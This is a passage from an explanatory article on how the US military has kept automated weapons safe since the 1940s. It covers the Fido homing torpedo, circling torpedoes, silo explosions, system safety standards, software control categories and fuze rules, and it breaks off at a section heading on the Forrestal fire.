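# Safe operation of automated weapons in the US military since the 1940s, and its lessons for governing autonomy

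## What an automated weapon is and what operating it safely means

In an automated weapon, a machine performs at least one of the steps of finding, identifying, selecting and attacking a target. The US military has used such weapons since May 1943, when aircraft began dropping the Mk-24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, against German submarines. Fido detected a submarine's noise with underwater microphones and steered toward it without further help from the aircrew. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, counts it as the first mass-produced American weapon of this kind. Computerized air defense networks and heat-seeking missiles followed in the 1950s. In the 1980s, the military added the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, which can detect and fire at an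 incoming missile faster than a person could react.

The main danger is an unintended engagement, which is an attack on people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to hit. If the victims belong to one's own or an allied force, it is friendly fire. Over eighty years the armed services have tried to prevent such attacks by building limits into the weapons, using safety engineering and review boards, training crews, and restricting when crews may use automatic modes. In a few cases they refused to field a weapon that had worked in tests.

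Little of this history involves artificial intelligence as the term is now used. The computer in a ship's gun follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas an AI-enabled weapon uses software trained on data to recognize targets or make decisions. This difference matters when people use the record of old weapons to argue about new ones. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another. The same must be true of reassurance drawn from one type of weapon's safety record.

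### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to attacking it, which officers also call the detect-to-engage sequence or the kill chain. Suppose an aircraft approaches a warship. The ship's radar detects an echo that stands out from the background. The crew or a computer tracks the object by joining successive echoes into a path with a speed and a heading. A person or a computer must then identify the object, which means working out what it is and whose side it is on, and select it, which means choosing it for attack. Then the ship fires, and if the weapon is a missile, some device guides it to the target.

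Machines can take over any of these steps, and different weapons automate different ones. The table compares a heat-seeking air-to-air missile, a defensive gun in its automatic mode, and a loitering weapon, which flies over an area looking for something to attack.

| Step | AIM-9 heat-seeking missile | Phalanx ship's gun, automatic mode | LOCAAS loitering weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pilot, by eye or with the aircraft's radar | Gun's radar | Weapon's sensor |
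| Track | Pilot, then the missile's seeker | Gun's radar | Weapon's sensor |
| Identify | Pilot | Computer, from speed and course | Software, by comparison with stored signatures |
| Select | Pilot | Computer | Software |
| Fire | Pilot | Computer | Crew at launch, before the weapon has found a target |
| Guide | Missile | Computer, by correcting the aim | Weapon |

The AIM-9 missile first saw combat in 1958. Its seeker senses the infrared radiation of a hot engine, and after launch the missile steers to keep that heat source in view. Friendly jets also have hot engines, so only the pilot can judge whose engine the seeker has detected.

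With the Phalanx, the human decision comes earlier and is more general. The Phalanx is a radar-directed Gatling gun, a ship's last defense against missiles that may be seconds from impact. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, described its use to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026). When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that can target and hit them automatically. The operator approves a way of responding to whatever arrives, without choosing individual missiles.

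LOCAAS, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, reversed the order of the steps, because a crew would have fired it before anyone or anything had detected the target. Its developers wanted to catch mobile missile launchers like those Iraq hid from American aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. The weapon could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack a launcher it found there. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it.

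Most of the later accidents involved errors in identification, and designers have relied on two aids for it. One is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The aircraft could also be an ally with a broken transponder or the wrong code, or an airliner, which does not carry the military codes.

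The other aid is a target library, a stored set of signatures of the targets a weapon may attack. The weapon's software compares what its sensor picks up with the library and ignores anything that does not match. This keeps a weapon built to attack missile launchers from attacking a bus, provided the software can tell the two apart. But a match shows only that an object resembles a type of target, not who owns it or who is standing next to it.

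### Semi-autonomous, autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The American categories come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
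- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon system whose operators can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

An "operator" here is always a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had dropped "human" from its 2012 phrase "human operator" but had added a definition of an operator as a person. People often describe the same categories by saying that a human is in the loop (semi-autonomous), on the loop (operator-supervised) or out of the loop (autonomous). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets and deciding to engage them, not on the weapon's technical sophistication. A crude weapon can therefore be autonomous while a very advanced one is semi-autonomous.

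According to Work, a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person activates it. His account of the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, shows how much target selection a semi-autonomous weapon can do. The bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles, and each munition finds and attacks a vehicle without a person deciding which one. The CBU-105 still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group of vehicles beforehand.

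The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a general class such as a model of tank. An officer who picks out one column of tanks can know where it is, which way it is heading and what else is on the road, while one who releases a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model within an area knows something about the area, and that knowledge becomes more dated as the search continues. For this reason, Work rates the risk of unintended engagements as higher for autonomous weapons. He reports that Pentagon leaders turned LOCAAS down because they feared such engagements, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

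Some weapons are hard to classify as either semi-autonomous or autonomous. Certain homing missiles switch on their seekers only after launch, far from the aircraft or ship that fired them. The department treats these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. The classification therefore depends on the crew's tactics and on a probability, as well as on the missile. The Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s is harder to classify, though Work calls it autonomous. A crew fired it at a particular enemy ship, on a bearing and at an estimated range, which suggests that a human selected the target. But if the missile found nothing there, it began a radar search of the whole area that the ship could have reached since launch, and it might have found a different ship.

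Because of cases like these, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), call autonomy a spectrum and recommend asking how autonomous a weapon is. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would keep the official categories and update them. The definitions above date from January 2023, and their wording may change regardless of this debate. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update the directive.

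Supervision protects people only if the supervisor is ready to overrule the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants, makes that less likely. An operator who has watched a computer label a hundred tracks correctly has little reason to doubt the next label and may have only seconds to question it. Horowitz worries more about this bias among senior commanders who use software such as the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence onto a screen and can recommend courses of action. Such software is not a weapon, since people decide what to do with its output, but commanders who accept a bad recommendation without question can still send a sound weapon to the wrong place.

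### Safety, lawfulness and effectiveness

People who argue about whether these weapons "work" often mean different things. A weapon is safe, as the term is used here, if it does what its operator and commander intend and does not attack anything else. An attack is lawful if it complies with the law of war, which among other things requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. A weapon is effective if it defeats an enemy who is trying to defeat it.

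Whether a weapon is safe is a separate question from whether it is effective or used lawfully. A torpedo that reliably hits the ship its crew chose is safe in this sense, even if the crew commits a crime by choosing a hospital ship. A missile that always chases a decoy into the sea may be useless without endangering anybody. A gun that destroys every incoming missile but occasionally shoots down a friendly helicopter is effective but unsafe.

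The Department of Defense handles these matters through separate requirements. Engineers apply system safety, which means identifying, rating and controlling hazards throughout a system's life. Lawyers review the weapon's legality, and testers try it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. These steps don't determine whether a particular attack is lawful. Horowitz points out that the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons, while the decision to attack with any weapon, from a bow and arrow to a guided missile, is governed by the law of war and the Pentagon's own rules on the use of force.

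Safety is not fully separate from legality or effectiveness. The department's glossary defines unintended engagements to include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so the safety standard includes a legal one. Making a weapon safer can also make it less effective. The department says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it rules out doing this by never firing.

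Horowitz is more optimistic. He argues that an unsafe weapon is by definition one that does not work well, and that soldiers whose lives depend on a weapon have every incentive to make sure it works well. That seems persuasive for a missile that might turn back on the aircraft that launched it. It is much less persuasive for a crew that must choose between shooting at an unidentified aircraft and waiting to see whether it attacks, because waiting is safer for the people in the aircraft but more dangerous for the crew.

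A weapon can also make an unintended engagement while working perfectly. Horowitz gives a hypothetical case in which a pilot believes that an enemy radar is operating in a certain place and launches a missile that homes on radar signals. Some distance out, the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar on the roof of a school and destroys it. Every component worked, and the same flight would have counted as a hit on a test range. But if the pilot meant to destroy an isolated radar and would never have fired at a school, the missile attacked people whom nobody intended to attack. Whether the attack was also unlawful depends on what the pilot and the commander knew and what precautions they took.

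The fault in this case is that the weapon does not suit its surroundings. Firing a radar-homing missile is reasonable in open desert where every radar belongs to an enemy battery, but reckless in a city. The department's list of causes of failure covers such cases by including "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" alongside malfunctions, coding errors and jamming. A high reliability figure therefore does not show that a weapon is safe to use in a place unlike the one where engineers measured its reliability.

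### The dispute over the record

Work writes that American weapons with autonomous functions have proved "effective, reliable, and safe in combat" over eight decades. He compares them with earlier weapons, noting that half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War exploded more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, whereas guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average. He adds that people make many of the worst mistakes. According to an analysis he cites, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and human operators made most of those misidentifications. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Work attributes this to the mental overload of the ship's commanders and writes that better automation might have prevented it.

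Critics respond by citing accidents, such as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. They also note that the military has used its more autonomous weapons only under narrow conditions. Human Rights Watch adds that the Pentagon acknowledges in its own policy that such weapons can fail in many ways.

There is little disagreement about the narrow conditions. Work himself says that the military has pursued autonomous weapons "only for rigidly prescribed situations". His example of a low-risk design is CAPTOR, a mine fielded in 1979 that released a homing torpedo at passing submarines. It lay in deep water where there were no civilian objects, it did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. Work's sentence about safety in combat comes at the end of a passage on munitions that attack targets a person has already selected.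 He also describes weapons that search an area for their own targets, but of these, the anti-ship Tomahawk never saw combat and LOCAAS never entered service.

Work takes this restraint as evidence that the military can be trusted with more autonomy, since it has shown that it will give up a weapon it considers too risky. A skeptic can reply that a good record in deep water and against incoming missiles is very little evidence of how safely a weapon would search for vehicles on a road that civilians also use.

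## Homing torpedoes and their built-in safeguards in the 1940s

An ordinary torpedo of the Second World War could not detect a target. It followed the course its crew had set, using a gyroscope (a spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing the same way) as a fixed reference. When the torpedo drifted, its steering gear moved the rudder to bring it back. The Mk 24 Fido steered toward sound, which created a danger that no earlier American torpedo had posed, since Allied ships and submarines make sound too. *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development*, which E. W. Jolie wrote for the Navy in 1978, states that the homing torpedoes of that war picked up a sound and then "indiscriminately attacked the source".

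### How Fido worked

Scientists first met at Harvard on 10 December 1941 to discuss the Navy's request for a homing torpedo. The resulting torpedo was seven feet long and weighed 680 pounds, including 92 pounds of explosive. An electric motor drove it at 12 knots (about 14 miles per hour) for some 4,000 yards, or about ten minutes.

The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a chapter in a history of Navy torpedoes, describes how the torpedo steered by sound. Four hydrophones around the middle of its body, on the left, right, top and bottom, picked up the noise of a submarine's propeller, which comes mainly from bubbles forming and collapsing around the blades. If the noise came from the left, the torpedo's body partly shielded the right-hand hydrophone, so the left-hand signal was stronger. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other and turned the rudder toward the stronger side, by an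 angle proportional to the difference. As the torpedo swung toward the source, the two signals evened out and the rudder straightened. The top and bottom hydrophones controlled the dive and climb in the same way.

A depth gauge and a pendulum held the torpedo at a fixed depth until it detected a strong enough sound. During the search it ran in a preset circle, according to Tom Pelick, a torpedo engineer writing for the Naval Submarine League.

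The torpedo had to be slow because at a higher speed its own noise would have masked the target's. Twelve knots was enough to catch a submerged submarine but not most ships under way.

Fido was more automated than the Navy's ordinary torpedoes and received far more testing. Bell Telephone Laboratories, one of its two developers, made 192 test runs in the water between April and October 1942, and Harvard made about as many. The standard submarine torpedo, the Mk 14, was tested much less. Before the war, torpedoes were so expensive and scarce that the Navy never fired a production model at a real target (Cox, 2017, *H-008-3*). In combat the Mk 14 ran about ten feet too deep, and many exploded early or not at all. Its failures show that a simpler weapon is not necessarily more dependable.

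Fido performed well in combat. *A Brief History* counts about 340 launches by Allied forces, 204 of them at submarines, with 37 submarines sunk and 18 damaged. American crews, who had more opportunity to train with the weapon, sank a submarine in 22 percent of their 142 attacks, while attacks with aircraft depth charges succeeded 9.5 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two weapons suited different situations, and Fido could not attack a submarine on the surface. *A Brief History* dates Fido's first sinking to July 1943, but the Naval Submarine League credits a Navy flying boat with using it to sink U-640 on 14 May. The earlier date fits better with the delivery of 500 torpedoes by that month.

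### Keeping the torpedo away from friendly vessels

Harvard's engineers saw the hazard during testing. According to Pelick, one early prototype turned toward a distant fishing boat as soon as they fired it, and was lost. A fisherman found the torpedo on the bottom after the war, with its homing system still working.

Fido's main safeguard was a minimum depth of about 40 feet. If the torpedo climbed above that depth while following a sound, the depth gauge and pendulum took over again and sent it back down. Few ships of the time reached 40 feet below the waterline, so a torpedo that stayed below that depth would pass under a friendly hull. The designers relied on depth because they had no way to recognize a destroyer by its sound.

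This protected ships, but it also protected German submarines on the surface. It did not protect submerged friendly submarines, which sounded much like enemy ones and operated at the same depths. Only people could tell the two apart. The wartime *United States Fleet Anti-Submarine Instructions* required briefers to tell every aircrew, before takeoff, which friendly units it might meet and where bombing restrictions and sanctuaries for friendly submarines applied. These rules also covered depth bombs, but they mattered more for Fido, which could travel two miles after it was dropped.

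Allied aircraft also had a rule against dropping homing torpedoes while working with surface ships that were hunting submarines. The depth ceiling should have kept the torpedoes from rising to hit a ship's hull, so the rule suggests that commanders did not want to rely on the ceiling alone. They had some reason for caution, since a homing torpedo once chased the British escort carrier HMS *Biter*. The ceiling may have been working at the time, because it did not necessarily stop a torpedo from following a ship's noise from below. Other chases may have gone unnoticed, since a torpedo that ran out of battery under a friendly ship would have left little evidence.

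When the Navy adapted Fido for submarines, it had to reverse the torpedo's depth safeguard. The new version, the Mk 27 or "Cutie", was designed to attack the escort ships that hunted American submarines. Because its targets were on the surface and the submarine to protect was below, engineers replaced Fido's depth ceiling with a floor, a switch that prevented homing below a certain depth. They also added wooden rails to fit the torpedo into a submarine's tubes, and new controls for warming up, starting and arming it. The torpedo left the tube under its own power, which was quieter than the usual blast of air.

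The torpedo's depth floor protected the submarine that fired it only if the submarine was below that floor. R. C. Gillette, also writing for the Naval Submarine League, describes how USS *Sea Owl* first tried the weapon in the Yellow Sea in November 1944. The captain went down to 150 feet so that Cutie could not home on his own boat, then fired at a small patrol craft and crippled it. In July 1945, USS *Haddo* could not go that deep, because two escorts were chasing it off the coast of Korea and the captain had to dive in only 80 feet of water. The crew released two Cuties anyway and hoped they would not turn back. One sank a frigate, and the other escort stopped to pick up survivors. The captain's decision was probably right, since the escorts were the more immediate threat, but he fired the weapon outside the conditions that made it safe.

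The Navy counted 106 Cutie torpedoes fired and 33 hits, which sank 24 ships and damaged nine. Gillette counts only seven fired by submarines and attributes the rest to other platforms, which is hard to reconcile with a torpedo built for submarine tubes.

Another safeguard was to delay homing until the torpedo was well clear of the submarine. The basic Cutie had no gyroscope to hold it on a straight course first. A later version, the Mk 27 Mod 3, had one, but the manufacturer had finished only six when the war ended. The larger Mk 28, another submarine torpedo, ran straight for 1,000 yards before its homing system switched on, so it could not react to any sound until it was that far from the submarine, whatever the submarine's depth.

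Submarines fired only about 14 Mk 28s during the war, and four hit. *A Brief History* attributes the misses to poor training and a tendency among crews to assume that homing would correct any error in aiming. This was an early case of automation bias, though it led to missed shots rather than deaths.

### The torpedoes that sank *Tullibee* and *Tang*

Two American submarines are generally believed to have been sunk by their own torpedoes, but as far as anyone can tell, neither torpedo was a homing type. *Tang* was hit by an ordinary gyro-guided Mk 18. Nobody knows which model hit *Tullibee*, but the accident happened before the first deliveries of the Cutie homing torpedo.

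A gyro-guided torpedo circles when its steering stays turned to one side. This can happen if the gyroscope fails or gives a false direction, or if the rudder jams. Because the torpedo travels much faster than the submarine that fired it, it can come all the way around before the submarine has moved out of the circle.

On the night of 26 March 1944, USS *Tullibee* attacked a Japanese convoy north of Palau, firing two torpedoes at a transport from 3,000 yards. A minute or two later, an explosion destroyed the submarine. Of the 80 men aboard, only Clifford Kuykendall, a gunner's mate who had been on the bridge, survived. The Navy Department Library's *Tullibee (SS 284)* relies on his statement. He reasoned that the submarine's own torpedo had caused the blast, because he knew where the escorts were and believed none of them could have caused it.

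The evidence that USS *Tang* was hit by its own torpedo is much better, because men on the bridge saw it happen. On the night of 24 October 1944, *Tang* had two torpedoes left to finish off a damaged transport. The crew spent about an hour checking them, pulling them partly out of their tubes to inspect the gyroscopes and make sure the steering moved freely. The first ran straight. The second curved sharply left, broke the surface and circled back. The captain, Richard O'Kane, called for emergency speed and swung the submarine away, but the torpedo struck near the stern, and nine of the 87 men aboard survived.

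The Navy's 1949 war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, shows why the arming mechanism did not protect the submarine from its own torpedo. As the torpedo moved, water turned a small propeller, which armed the warhead after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. This kept a torpedo from exploding just outside the tube. But the mechanism measured how far the torpedo had traveled through the water, not how far it was from the submarine, so a circling torpedo still armed. *Tang*'s torpedo hit about 20 seconds after firing, or about eight seconds after it armed. Later rules for fuzes and arming also had to account for the difference between the distance a weapon has traveled and its distance from the people the safeguard should protect.

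Cox lists circling among the four main defects of the older Mk 14 and says the Navy never completely solved it. We Are The Mighty, a popular military history site, counts 24 definite cases of circling, including the two sinkings, and attributes them to gyroscopes that failed to straighten a torpedo's path. This may explain some cases, since crews often set a torpedo to turn onto a new course after leaving the tube. It does not obviously explain the sinking of *Tang*, because O'Kane had pointed the submarine at the target and the torpedo had no turn to complete.

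Submarines fired about 14,750 torpedoes during the war, so 24 cases would be roughly one in 600. The true rate was probably higher. The Navy learned what had happened to the two submarines only because a few men survived both the explosions and Japanese prison camps. Other American submarines vanished without survivors, and nobody knows whether a circling torpedo sank any of them, so the safety record may leave out accidents that killed everyone aboard.

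The Navy responded with the anti-circular-run device, which it was still developing in 1949. Such a device stops the motor or keeps the warhead from exploding if the torpedo turns back more than a set angle from its launch heading. It must not depend on the gyroscope whose failure caused the turn. It suits straight-running torpedoes better than homing ones, which may have to turn around to follow a target, so designers of homing torpedoes still needed depth limits and a straight run at the start. The crew of the postwar Mk 35 could set the course and distance it ran before searching, as well as the minimum and maximum depths of the search, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

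### The Bat, and what the early homing weapons had in common

The Navy also used homing in a glide bomb, the Bat, which went into action in 1945. Work calls it the first radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb used in combat. An aircraft released it toward a ship, and the bomb sent out radar pulses and steered toward the echo. This method suits open sea, where a steel ship reflects far more radar energy back to the bomb than the water around it. Near a coast, hills and harbor buildings also reflect strongly, and these unwanted echoes, called clutter, can hide the ship's echo or give the bomb a stronger one to follow.

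Engineers working on torpedoes that sent out their own sound pulses had a similar problem with echoes from the seabed and the surface. Harvard's design for one of these torpedoes, the Mk 32, rejected echoes from stationary objects by checking for the change in pitch that a moving object causes. This narrowed the range of possible targets, but it would not have excluded a moving friendly vessel.

None of these weapons could distinguish an enemy from a friend. Each reacted to one kind of target, and its users tried to release it only where any target of that kind was likely to be hostile. There were few bystanders far out in the Atlantic, though a fishing boat could turn up anywhere, as Harvard's testers had found. The weapons also stopped within minutes. Fido could travel only about two miles before its battery ran down, so an aircrew that had checked the surrounding water had seen most of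 the ships the torpedo could reach, and others had little time to arrive. The later CAPTOR mine had to remain active for much longer because it waited for a submarine to come to it.

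## Missile accidents, system safety and review boards from the 1950s

All of Fido's parts fitted inside a seven-foot body, and a small team could understand them all. In the 1950s the Air Force and the Navy began connecting radars, computers and weapons that were often many miles apart. Engineers could no longer judge such a system by inspecting its parts separately, because a fault in one part could cause damage through another. The military learned this mainly from missiles that exploded in their silos.

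### Computers that linked radars to weapons

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the Air Force's system for defending North America against Soviet bombers. Its first control center opened in 1958. Radar stations sent their detections to the center over telephone lines, and a computer combined them into tracks on the operators' screens. Identification staff compared the tracks with filed flight plans. If a track matched no plan and nobody could explain it, an officer could assign a fighter to it. The computer then calculated a course to intercept the aircraft and could send steering commands directly to the fighter's autopilot. It also guided the Bomarc, an unmanned interceptor missile, until the missile was close enough to use its own radar.

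SAGE's computer did the tracking and much of the guidance, while people identified the aircraft and decided whether to attack. The system ran until the early 1980s without facing a bomber raid, so its record provides little evidence of how often its operators would have misidentified aircraft during one.

The Naval Tactical Data System did similar work for ships and went to sea for trials in 1961. Ships in a group exchanged tracks by radio, so each crew could see aircraft that only another ship's radar had detected. The computer could also rank the threats and recommend a weapon for each, but officers still decided whether to attack. Because the ships shared tracks, one operator's mistake in labeling a friendly aircraft hostile could appear on screens throughout the group.

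### The missiles that exploded in their silos

Early ballistic missiles flew to coordinates that planners had chosen and did not search for targets. Many of their worst accidents happened on the ground. The Atlas F stood in an underground silo with kerosene on board. Before a launch, its crew had to pump in liquid oxygen, which makes fuel burn violently, and raise the missile to the surface on an elevator. Four rehearsals of the loading ended in explosions.

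| Date | Missile and nearest base or town | What happened | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 1962 | Titan I, Chico, California | Explosions during a contractor's checks, after a vent and a valve became blocked | Missile; heavy damage to silo |
| 1 June 1963 | Atlas F, Walker Air Force Base, New Mexico | Explosion while loading propellant | Missile and silo |
| 13 February 1964 | Atlas F, Walker | Explosion while loading propellant | Missile and silo |
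| 9 March 1964 | Atlas F, Walker | Explosion while loading propellant | Missile and silo |
| 14 May 1964 | Atlas F, Altus Air Force Base, Oklahoma | Explosion while loading propellant | Missile and silo |
| 9 August 1965 | Titan II, Searcy, Arkansas | Fire while contractors modified the silo | 53 workers killed |

NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) reports that four of the fleet's 71 Atlas F missiles were lost within 18 months of the missiles becoming operational. It attributes such accidents to how the Air Force divided the work. Each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and nobody was responsible for problems that arose where these met. The Air Force had typically blamed aircraft accidents on pilot error, but it could not do this with missiles, which had no pilots. Pilots had also made some weaknesses in this division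 of work harder to see, because a skilled pilot can often land an aircraft with a broken part.

Testing parts separately misses accidents in which every part works as designed. Suppose a relief valve opens at the right pressure and a fan moves the right amount of air, so both pass their tests. If the valve releases oxygen next to the fan, and the fan blows it over equipment wet with kerosene, a spark can destroy the silo. An engineer can find this hazard only by studying the valve, the fan and the kerosene together.

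In 1962 the Air Force's ballistic missile division began requiring contractors to analyze the hazards of whole systems. The first of the four Atlas F silo explosions came later, so these accidents cannot have been the original reason for system safety, though they strengthened the case for it and are often used to illustrate the need. The Air Force issued a general system safety specification in 1963, the Department of Defense adopted a version in 1966, and the standard MIL-STD-882 replaced that version in July 1969.

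One of the new methods came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had also helped develop Fido. Its engineers were studying how the Minuteman missile might launch without authorization. They started with the unwanted launch and worked backward to the failures that could cause it. The resulting diagram, called a fault tree, shows where a single failure is enough to cause the accident and where several would have to coincide.

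### Rating a hazard and accepting the risk

The current edition of the standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, which the department amended in 2023. Engineers begin with a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to an accident, and rate how severe the accident could be:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
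- **Critical:** a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in the hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- **Marginal:** an injury that costs someone a day or more of work, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

Severe environmental damage can also put an accident in the higher categories. The engineers then rate the accident's likelihood from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million. The two ratings together give the level of risk.

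| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone therefore never rates as low unless the engineers eliminate it. Training and warnings do not count as elimination.

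Before a program exposes people to a known hazard, an official must formally accept the remaining risk. According to a briefing from NDIA (2015), a defense industry association, the program manager accepts low and medium risks, a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. In 2020 the Department of Defense moved its engineering rules into a separate instruction, *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020).

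All these officials are also responsible for getting weapons built, so they have reasons to accept a risk that a safety engineer would not. As a check, a representative of the units that will use the weapon must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Civilians and allied forces, who may also be in danger, have no representative in this process.

The standard also ranks the ways of reducing risk, from best to worst: choosing a design without the hazard, changing the design, adding safety devices, adding warning devices, and using procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. By this ranking, Fido's depth ceiling was a better safeguard than the preflight briefings about friendly submarines.

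The risk matrix works better for a leaking valve than for a mistaken attack. It puts one death in the same severity category as the deaths of everyone on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. It also requires a probability, and nobody can know in advance how often friendly aircraft will stray into a gun's range in a future war. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes replacing the probability with a measure of how effective the safeguards are. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to judge how well the safeguards will work in combat.

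Until 2023 the standard did not mention civilian harm by name. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes how a Pentagon plan to protect civilians led to the amendment. The plan called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon's attack after launch. Hales lists more modest changes, which define civilian harm, add reducing it to the standard's purposes, and include it among the examples of requirements a program should identify.

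A wider revision of the standard may follow. According to NDIA (2024), a working group found 62 gaps in it, and the Air Force could prepare a new edition if the department approved one. An Air Force safety supplement from May 2026 still refers to MIL-STD-882E (U.S. Air Force, 2026).

### Software that nobody can interrupt

Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve will stick by testing a thousand of them. Testing many copies of a program does not give a similar estimate, because every copy contains the same errors, and whether an error causes harm depends on the conditions in which the program runs. According to the standard, past data cannot give the probability that a software function will fail. Analysts who draw fault trees often assume that the software will fail and set the probability at 1, according to an NDIA briefing.

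The standard therefore rates software by how much control it has, rather than by probability. Engineers ask how much the software can do before a person or an independent safety device can stop it. The table lists the five categories and the work each requires when an accident could be catastrophic.

| Control category | What the software does | Required analysis and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of planned intervention to prevent an accident | Requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
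| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays a warning on which an operator must act immediately | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | Requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
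| No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | None |

The safety standard uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" to describe whether anything can stop a fault from causing an accident, while the policy on autonomous weapons uses them to describe who selects the target. A missile that attacks only the ship its crew chose is semi-autonomous under the policy, but its steering software may be autonomous under the safety standard if nobody can intervene after launch.

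Suppose engineers are assessing a ship's gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. One hazard is that it will fire at a friendly helicopter. They would follow roughly the steps that NDIA sets out in another briefing:

1. **Rate the hazard.** The accident could kill the helicopter's crew, so it is catastrophic. If the engineers expect it to happen several times over the life of the fleet, its probability is occasional and the risk is high.
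2. **Find the software's degree of control.** One function decides that a track is an incoming missile and orders the gun to fire. In automatic mode it may act within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene reliably, so it is autonomous.
3. **Find the required rigor.** Autonomous control and a catastrophic accident call for analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing.
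4. **Do the work, or record that it is missing.** If the program skips any of it, the software's contribution to the risk counts as high. The manager must then pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk.
5. **Rate the hazard again.** The analysis might show that the software mistakes a fast helicopter for a slow missile. The engineers could change the speed limit and add a device that blocks firing toward the ship's landing approach. If that makes the accident remote, the risk falls to serious. If it becomes improbable, the risk is medium.

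The required work would stay the same if the operator had a button to stop the gun. At best, the button would move the software into the semi-autonomous category, which has the same requirements when a life is at stake. If the operator had to press a button to fire, only the code analysis would become unnecessary, and only if the system also had several independent safeguards. An operator who relies on the display that mislabeled the helicopter is not really independent of it.

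This method is demanding for software that engineers write line by line. It is much less certain that it can work for software trained on data, which has no comparable rules to inspect.

### Fuzes and the effects of launch

A fuze sets off a warhead, and until then it must keep the warhead from exploding. The Defense Department's fuze design standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to keep the fuze from arming. A different physical effect must release each feature, and at least one of these effects must occur after the weapon starts to move. The fuze must also delay arming until the weapon is a safe distance away.

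In an artillery shell, the acceleration of firing can release one lock and the shell's spin can release the other. Dropping the shell might release the first lock, but it will not make the shell spin thousands of times a minute. If each lock failed in one of every 1,000 accidents of a given kind, and the failures were independent, both would fail together in one of every million. If the same corrosion or assembly mistake could disable both, they could fail together far more often, so the rule requires two locks that are independent.

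The rule mainly protects people who store, carry and fire weapons. It would probably not have saved USS *Tang*, because the torpedo that sank the submarine had been launched and would have met both conditions for arming. It also cannot prevent a correctly launched missile from attacking the wrong aircraft.

Small drones make the rule harder to follow. A munition dropped from a hovering drone doesn't accelerate or spin like a shell, so its designers must find other effects to release the locks. Barth (2026), in *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes*, notes that drones carrying munitions increasingly depend on safe fuzes, which the Army board reviews.

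### The *Forrestal* fire and the Navy's review board

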